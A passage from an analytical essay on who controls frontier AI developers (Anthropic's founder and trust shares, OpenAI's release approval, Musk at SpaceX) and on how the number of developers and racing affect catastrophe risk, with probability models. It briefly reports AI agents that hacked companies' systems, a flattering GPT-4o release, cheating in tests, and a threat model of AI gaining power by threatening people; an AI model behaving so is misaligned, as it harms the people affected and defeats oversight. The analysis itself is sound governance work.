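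Neither special share carries any right to profits, so control barely depends on ownership. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% and still keep their control.

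The other five members are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has also worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company still considers him a co-founder. But Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann has no part in deciding how the group votes.

Anthropic has planned for founders who leave or disagree. The rules below come from Dina, Lichtenberg and two Reuters reports, which Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) and KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*.

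| Event | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| A founder quits, dies, sells too many shares or loses the job for "cause" | The founder can lose their place in the LLC |
| A founder wants to prepare for leaving | The founder can name several successors in order of preference and keep the list confidential |
| Most of the founders cannot agree how to vote | The special share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares |
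| Fewer than three members remain for 90 days | The founders' special share lapses |
| The founders' share has gone | The directors divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders cannot replace the whole board at once |
| Someone not bound by Anthropic's mission gains the trust's share | Directors must still follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose |

Having seven controllers protects Anthropic against the loss of any one of them. Suppose each founder has a 5% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and is not replaced. The chance of losing a sole controller within ten years would be about 40%, while the chance of losing at least five of seven would be about 10%. But founders may not leave independently. These seven left OpenAI as a group, and a serious quarrel could break them up just as quickly.

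The special share could outlast the founders whose judgment is supposed to justify it if their successors count towards the minimum of three members. Reuters, which saw a draft of the prospectus in September, reported that successors do count, but Lichtenberg's account mentions only founders. Anthropic describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but the public cannot assess successors whose names are secret.

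Seven people are also less likely than one to make a bad decision if they think independently. If each would make a particular mistake 20% of the time, at least four of the seven would make it only about 3% of the time. If half of each founder's risk came from a belief that all seven shared, that figure would rise to about 10%.

The founders probably share many beliefs about AI safety, since some of them met more than a decade ago and they left OpenAI together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies one belief as central to the business plan, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can improve their own successors. If that belief is wrong, a vote among the seven founders is unlikely to correct it.

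### Whether the trust is independent

The trust could correct it in principle, because its four directors can outvote the other three. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust, argues for it as a way for experts in AI and ethics to gain the power, over time, to choose most of the board.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their special share never expires. They serve one-year terms and elect future trustees themselves, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

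Critics doubt that this makes the trustees independent enough. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could either help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

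Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning any shares, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee.

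By late October, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People from other fields may question assumptions that AI researchers share, but they will need help judging technical arguments that a model is safe.

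The trustees also have to act through other people. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, who supervise the executives who decide what to build and release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring executives to refer a decision about a dangerous model to the board.

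A vacant seat can shift control of a board. When loops described the structure in early October, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive, Amodei, could normally break a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines.

Because the trust controls most board seats, stock exchange rules don't require Anthropic's nominations and governance committee to be independent, and the company has put Daniela Amodei on it. But the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust chose both.

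Another dispute concerns who can overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of investors abolish the trust. Fried, a Harvard law professor, sees this as an advantage. He told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that trustees who could lose their positions would push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". That limit is a problem for anyone who wants the trust to stop a profitable but dangerous release.

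Both of those accounts came out before the October prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters. Investors may therefore have less power over the trustees than Fried described, and the founders may have more. That would protect the trust from investor pressure but make it a weaker check on the founders. Employees could refuse to support the founders, though almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

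### Who approves a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are clearer about who decides. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, although the foundation's safety committee can still halt the release.

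Altman can therefore reject his advisers' recommendation but cannot lawfully ignore the committee. But the committee depends on managers for information, and it could fail to stop a dangerous release if they leave something out. Suppose a chief executive would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous models. If the committee stopped half of those, 5% of dangerous models would reach the public. If managers told it about only 60% of the wrongly approved models, and it stopped half of the ones it heard about, 7% would.

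Fried told Gioino that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, so they too could overreach and damage the company and its mission. He thinks the present directors, whom he describes as Altman's choice, probably won't do anything drastic. He worries about their successors, because a governance arrangement has to work for decades.

### Musk's control of SpaceX

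Control is much simpler at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Elon Musk is the founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May before its stock market listing, describes two classes of voting shares. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, while shares in the other class carry ten and let their holders elect a majority of the board.

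Musk holds enough shares of both classes to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. He can choose a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the votes in the class with ten votes per share, and the rest as long as he holds most of the votes overall. No trust or foundation chooses any of the directors.

SpaceX told investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk and that he "does not devote his full time and attention" to the company, according to Moneywise. He also runs Tesla and is involved in Neuralink and The Boring Company. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX called him the "driving force" behind its growth but has no key-person insurance on him. A policy would pay SpaceX if it lost him, but it would not replace his decisions or protect anyone else from them.

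Of the three developers, SpaceX probably has the most key-person risk. An employee with a worrying test result may struggle to get Musk's attention because he also works on rockets and cars, and a director who wants to overrule him can expect to lose the next board election. Shareholders cannot force him to make a reckless release or stop him from making one.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

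In early 2026, Anthropic refused to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump responded in February by telling the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War (the Pentagon) also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", meaning a danger to national security.

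The courts have disagreed about the government's response. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

In this dispute, Anthropic's leaders accepted a commercial cost to keep a limit on how people use their models. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Leaders who answered mainly to short-term investors might have given way.

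The case is weaker evidence that founders need a guaranteed majority of votes. Anthropic's founders did not yet have their special share when they refused. The share would not have protected them much anyway, because it stops shareholders from outvoting them but does not stop a government from cancelling contracts. In June, another government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The political risks that Nolan found in the prospectus include nationalisation.

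A refusal keeps AI out of a disputed use only if no other capable developer agrees to supply it. If Anthropic were the only frontier developer, its refusal would block that use until its leaders changed their minds or the government forced them to comply. With several developers, officials need only one that accepts their terms.

Whether relying on a few leaders' judgment is good or bad depends partly on who should decide how AI is used. People who agree with Anthropic's limits may prefer a sole developer with firm leaders, because no competitor could offer the government looser terms. But the government could then get everything it wanted with one successful threat against those leaders. People who think an elected government should decide how its armed forces use lawful technology object that a few executives at a sole developer would have a veto over national policy.

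### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Leaders also depend on what their employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

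The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator whose researchers had studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

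Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have good reasons for talking to an outside evaluator and still break a rule about what to share. Developers need such rules because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But OpenAI wrote the rules and chose the penalty, and outsiders cannot tell whether the penalty was fair without seeing what the researchers shared.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Suppose five people notice a dangerous fault, and each independently has a 30% chance of pressing the matter with senior managers or an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone does falls to 23%. A leader with excellent judgment could then approve a dangerous model because nobody had objected.

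Nobody has measured how much the dismissals changed what OpenAI's staff report. OpenAI could reduce the fear by stating clearly what researchers may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside management review dismissals that involve safety work. This would also help evaluators, who often rely on employees to tell them where to look.

### The case for leaving founders in charge

A founder who cares about safety and cannot lose control to investors can turn down money. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, when it could have sold the model more widely. It also chose not to build image and video generators so it could use the computing power for research and safety. The decision about generators is a less convincing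 example, because focusing on fewer products can also be good business.

Founders who are free to put safety first may not do so. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as ruling out most measures to slow frontier development unless the whole industry adopts them. A founder who is sincere about safety may still decide that falling behind would be worse than taking a risk.

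Founder control does not seem to hurt investors on average. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on extra votes, and share prices are a poor measure of safety.

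Fried and Reiter argue more directly against relying on independent guardians, because such guardians can achieve the opposite of what they intend. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner.

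Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American state pension funds sold Unilever shares. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream businesses from the rest of the company.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors who distrusted him lost their seats. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given guardians this kind of power over investors, and the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced a serious test. Two bad experiences are a reason to design such bodies carefully, but too few to show that guardians usually fail. Both involved a drastic step, and a guardian who can delay a single product may provoke less resistance.

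Concentrated control also allows faster action. A chief executive with clear authority can stop a release within minutes, while a board may need days to meet and understand the problem. Fried warns that having to persuade Anthropic's trust or its directors could "throw sand in the gears." OpenAI's staff noticed several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the tests continued. One person with the information and the authority to act might have stopped the tests.

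A company can let one person stop a release without letting that person approve one alone. Suppose three people independently review each model. Each recognises a dangerous model 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, acting alone | 60% | 10% |
| A majority of the three | 65% | 3% |
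| Any one of the three | 94% | 27% |

Letting any reviewer stop a release catches many more of the dangerous models than relying on one person, and is just as fast, but it also delays more than a quarter of the safe ones. Those delays are worth accepting if the danger is a catastrophe and someone can quickly clear up a false alarm, though a company in a close race may not want to accept them. OpenAI's safety committee already has a veto of this kind. At SpaceX, Musk could replace any director who tried to veto a release.

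## Why the least cautious developer may decide the outcome

A founder who cares about safety can hold back their own company's model but not a competitor's. If one release is enough to cause a catastrophe, the outcome depends on the developer most willing to go ahead. This is probably the strongest argument against having many developers, and it applies even when all of them mean well.

### The unilateralist's curse

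The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a risky act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few of them could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

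Their model fits AI releases easily. Each of N developers estimates how much good a release would do for the world, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error. If V is negative, a developer wrongly goes ahead only when its error is larger than −V. Let F(−V) be the probability that the error is smaller than that. All N developers then hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so:

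P(at least one releases) = 1 − F(−V)^N

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure, where a failure is now a misjudgment. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth.

| True value of the release | One developer | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
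| −0.5 | 31% | 67% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 40% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 7% | 21% |

A release worth −1 goes ahead 16% of the time with one developer and 82% of the time with ten. The ten developers' estimates are unbiased, and their average tends to be close to the true value. But the release depends on the highest estimate, which averages about +0.5.

Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder has often paid too much, because everyone else who could have bid thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

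The results depend on how large the harm is compared with the errors in developers' estimates of it. Developers would rarely misjudge an obviously disastrous release. But if a release were ten times as harmful and their errors were also ten times as large, they would go ahead just as often. The unilateralist's curse is therefore most dangerous with new kinds of AI system, because nobody has the experience to estimate their harm well.

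Real developers also have commercial motives, which the model leaves out. If each of three developers adds 0.5 to its estimate because a release would be profitable, the chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead rises from 40% to 67%. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

Fear of catastrophe can make a developer less cautious. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's becomes more willing to move first as the catastrophe it fears gets worse. Several developers can each believe their own system is the safest, though at most one of them is right.

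### Any one developer or all of them

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project, while in a hierarchy every unit must.

Suppose each of N units independently approves a project with probability a. A polyarchy, where one unit's approval is enough, approves the project with probability 1 − (1 − a)^N. A hierarchy, where every unit must approve, does so with probability a^N. The first probability is higher for both good and bad projects, so a polyarchy accepts more bad projects and a hierarchy rejects more good ones.

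The table below applies this to three developers with the same errors as before. Half of the proposed releases are good, worth +1 each, and half are harmful. The last two columns give the average value per proposed release, first when a harmful release is worth −1 and then when it is worth −10.

| Who has to approve | Harmful releases that go ahead | Good releases blocked | Average value, harm of 1 | Average value, harm of 10 |
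|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 40% | 0.4% | 0.30 | −1.52 |
| A sole developer | 16% | 16% | 0.34 | −0.37 |
| Two of three | 7% | 7% | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| All three | 0.4% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.28 |

When good and harmful releases matter equally, letting any developer go ahead is no worse than requiring all of them to agree, and a majority vote does best. When the harm is ten times as large, requiring all of them to agree does best, and letting any one developer decide does worst by far. The last column assumes that developers misjudge more harmful releases as often as less harmful ones, which may be too pessimistic.

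Frontier AI is close to a polyarchy, because a developer doesn't need its competitors' permission to release a model. This helps useful products reach the public, since a second developer may release something that the first wrongly rejected. The case against having many developers therefore depends on how often a harmful release would be a catastrophe rather than just a bad product.

### Drawing from an urn

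The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies are useful or have mixed effects, but a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that people will eventually draw it unless they become much better at preventing and policing dangerous acts.

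Some replies to Forethought's essay on merging the leading Western developers applied this to AI projects. Each project that builds a very powerful AI draws a ball, which may or may not be a system that does what its developer intends. They argued that a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good, because attacking is easier than defending. People die easily and permanently, and an AI could gain power by threatening a few of them. The world should therefore draw as rarely as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use any safe AI to improve the odds of the next draw.

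The urn argument, unlike the curse, doesn't require developers to disagree. Each extra draw adds risk even if they all hold the same accurate beliefs. The curse applies when developers disagree about the same act, such as publishing a dangerous method that they have all discovered.

The two problems also need different solutions. A vote among ten developers can stop the most optimistic one from acting alone. But if they vote to go ahead and each trains its own system, there are still ten chances for a system to fail.

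People who favor having several projects replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. One success could protect everyone if the developer shared its method or produced convincing evidence that the usual methods were dangerous. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of making its AI safe. Going from one project to five raises the chance of at least one success from 40% to 92%, but it also raises the chance of at least one failure from 60% to 99%. Whether five projects are much safer or much more dangerous than one therefore depends on whether a single success would protect the world or a single failure would ruin it.

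### Whether careful developers can contain a reckless one

Both arguments depend on a harm that one developer can cause alone and that nobody can repair. Many releases can be reversed. OpenAI took about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with the old one. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a milder curse remains even for reversible acts, because undoing them takes resources and some of the damage may happen before anyone notices.

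Careful developers might limit the damage from a reckless one. They could use their own models to find and repair the software flaws that a dangerous AI would exploit, help detect it, or help cloud companies cut off its computing power.

How well containment has to work depends on how likely each developer is to fail. If failures are rare and independent, the thresholds match the earlier ones for rivals that all catch the same mistakes. With five developers, the others must contain more than 80% of failures to make the group safer than a sole developer. In the pessimistic example above, where each of five projects fails 60% of the time, containment would have to work only 43% of the time when at least one project had succeeded. People who think a sole developer would probably fail therefore have a stronger reason to want several developers for defence.

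Nobody knows how often containment would work, and it probably depends on the type of attack. A three-month lead over a reckless developer might be long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus. An attacker also needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed.

*AI risk model* (2016) points out that if the first developer to deploy a very effective AI can dominate the rest, more careful developers may never get to deploy theirs. It also expresses doubt that people could protect themselves by playing AIs with conflicting goals against each other.

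Setting a good example may not be enough either. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports on a December 2026 letter in which Shaya Zarkesh told his former colleagues at Anthropic that the company's safety standards may have little effect on competitors unless the labs trust each other and cooperate. If he is right, a careful developer will find it hard to get a careless one to change, even after showing it how.

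Reducing the number of frontier developers doesn't solve the problem if the reckless actor is outside that group. *AGI in a vulnerable world* considers a future in which individuals can get much more computing power, and human-level AI is much easier to build unsafely than safely. Knowledge spreads quickly in machine learning, and the post argues that large AI organisations probably couldn't keep their software secret from determined thieves. In such a world, having one or two careful companies at the frontier would mainly provide a head start on preparing defences.

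### When developers make the same misjudgment

The curse weakens when developers' errors are correlated. Suppose a release again has a true value of −1, but the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one of three developers goes ahead falls from 40% to 32%, and with ten developers it falls from 82% to 54%. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16% however many there are.

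Frontier developers seem to share some errors. In September 2026, Google announced that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). Google was the third leading developer to disclose such break-ins within about two months, after OpenAI and Anthropic. All three had apparently overestimated their control over their agents.

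Shared errors reduce the extra danger from having many developers, but they also make it less useful for developers to consult each other. Developers might even become more confident when they learn that their competitors agree with them.

The curse also can't explain a risky act that everyone recognises as harmful. That same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that developers must slow down how quickly they make models more capable, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to Millar. If all three meant it but still kept developing models at full speed, competition would explain that better than differences in judgment.

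### When the sole developer is the reckless one

With only one developer, fewer people can make a reckless decision, but that developer may still be reckless. Suppose each chief executive has a 10% chance of being reckless. Among five developers, the chance that at least one has a reckless chief executive is 41%. For a sole developer, the chance is 10% at any given time, but if it has five chief executives in succession, the chance that at least one is reckless is also 41%.

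Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system. A very capable person at the top can greatly improve later appointments, and a poor one can presumably worsen them to a similar degree. A sole AI developer might therefore be unusually careful for one decade and unusually careless the next.

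A reckless leader of a sole developer would also face less resistance. Employees would have no careful competitor to join, customers could not switch, and officials would have fewer independent experts to ask. Forethought points out that a single project could have formal checks and balances, but that these would be policies, which people can change. A company's need to keep up with its competitors is harder to abolish.

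Supporters of fewer developers can reasonably reply that a developer can push the frontier forward by itself but can pause it only if it has no competitors there. Four careful developers therefore don't offset the risk from a reckless fifth, while a careful sole developer can stop and investigate for as long as it likes. By this argument, differences between developers are themselves dangerous, because an unusually reckless developer adds more risk than an unusually careful one removes.

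The differences between developers can be large. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests varied so much that an average is a poor guide to the worst developer, though the rates reflect the models' behaviour and not the companies' caution.

The world is much better off with a reckless developer among careful competitors than with a reckless developer alone, provided the competitors can contain its failures. Otherwise, the four competitors mainly add more possible sources of a catastrophe.

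### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could take a risky action alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

Developers can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may resolve their disagreement, but it can be slow, and people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. Sharing the information is also sometimes dangerous in itself.

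A developer that cannot consult the others can require a higher estimate of a release's value before going ahead. It should judge what the release is probably worth assuming that every other developer has decided against it. When true values and estimation errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average release is worth nothing, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four.

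With four developers, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts how often a release worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%, while a release worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse is not a flaw that affects all agents, because rational ones allow for it.

But the higher threshold has its full benefit only if every developer uses it. If three of the four use it and the fourth releases whenever its estimate is above zero, the chance of the harmful release rises from 9% to 21%. The least cautious developer then accounts for most of the remaining risk.

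Under the third remedy, developers keep their own opinions but must accept somebody else's decision. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think such a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse because the decision would no longer go to the most optimistic person, though nobody would accept it. In the example with three developers, a majority vote cuts the chance of the harmful release from 40% to 7%.

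A simple majority isn't always the best rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, treat the level of agreement a committee should require as a trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. This trade-off favours requiring more than a simple majority for releases that could cause a catastrophe.

Scientists have shown that such restraint is possible. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers have much more money at stake than those scientists did. National laws would only partly solve the problem, because the country most optimistic about a technology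 would be the most likely to allow it.

Choosing the voters is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who chose not to acquire the ability because they thought it was harmful. A vote among frontier developers would have this bias, since anyone who thought frontier AI was too dangerous to build would probably not be running a company that builds it. It would also leave out nearly everyone the release could harm.

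An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that the principle could help already powerful groups coordinate. Its example is a criminal cartel that lasts longer because its members defer to each other. AI developers that agreed to release models only together might prevent a catastrophe, but would also have more power over customers and governments.

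Another objection is that much scientific and social progress came from people who defied the majority. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They concede in the later paper that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse made them more balanced. The historical record is also weak evidence about irreversible catastrophes, because people could learn from most past mistakes and try again.

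The objection is stronger for whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. An employee who wants to warn outsiders about a dangerous AI model may be in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting the likely votes of outsiders as well as colleagues, and that count might have favored Ellsberg's leak. But an AI company's employee would have to guess what the public would think of evidence it had never seen.

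## How rivalry changes the risks each developer takes

Another developer can change how careful the existing ones are, so each developer's probability of failure, p, may depend on the number of developers, n. In the earlier example, five independent developers with a 2% chance of failure each had a 9.6% chance of at least one failure. If rivalry makes them hurry and doubles each one's chance to 4%, the chance of at least one failure rises to 18.5%. If rivalry instead makes them more careful and halves each one's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one failure falls to 4.9%.

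Under rivalry, every developer can understand a risk correctly and still take it, because holding back would let a competitor win. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, which depends on someone misjudging the danger.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus s is highest wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster, because the other teams never finish.

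A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. The shortcut does harm only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

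s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, each additional team leads all of them to take fewer precautions, because a team that is less likely to win is also less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Only one AI is ever finished, so this increase comes entirely from the teams' behaviour, not from extra chances to fail.

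The effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know and on how much ability matters. These figures come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 0.5. A higher μ means ability matters more relative to shortcuts.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
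| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams reduces the risk only when each team knows its own ability but not the others', and ability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ, the importance of ability, passes about 3.8.

When everyone's ability is public, how cautious the leader is depends on its lead over the second team. A leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win, but the second team is usually closer when there are more teams. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win the race while being very safe. The size of the lead can therefore matter as much as the number of developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development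 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants and found that falling behind led to unsafe development.

### Three labs competing for a prize

Gan numerically models a race between three labs that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research (fixed at 5%) and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about how to control AI when it reaches each dangerous level of capability.

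The labs go faster than they would if they acted together, for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Second, each lab counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, though a catastrophe would wipe out all three labs' stakes.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
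|---|---|---|---|
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% risk is an input to the model, not a finding. Gan took it, the 18 months and the three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The model adds a comparison between racing and a common rule. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

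The comparison turns on when a lab would accept one more month of delay. If V is the amount by which that month reduces the total hazard, a racing lab stops slowing down when:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ is how much a month's head start helps a lab in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month. For labs under a common rule, it equals r, so a month's delay must improve safety 33 times as much for racing labs to accept it.

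The contest seems to matter most, but its share depends on the order of the calculation, because the contest and the labs' failure to count the full hazard their research adds make each other worse. If the prize first stops rewarding speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the risk under rivalry and the risk under a common rule. If each lab first counts the full hazard, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest explains the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% in the lower-risk case.

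All of this assumes that labs learn more about safety when they have more time. If they learned nothing in the extra months, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them. A real industry would also be unlikely to accept the coordinated pace, which is close to a halt, for nearly six years.

When labs are required to do more safety work, they respond by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the racing risk only to 54%, because the labs also increase their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute.

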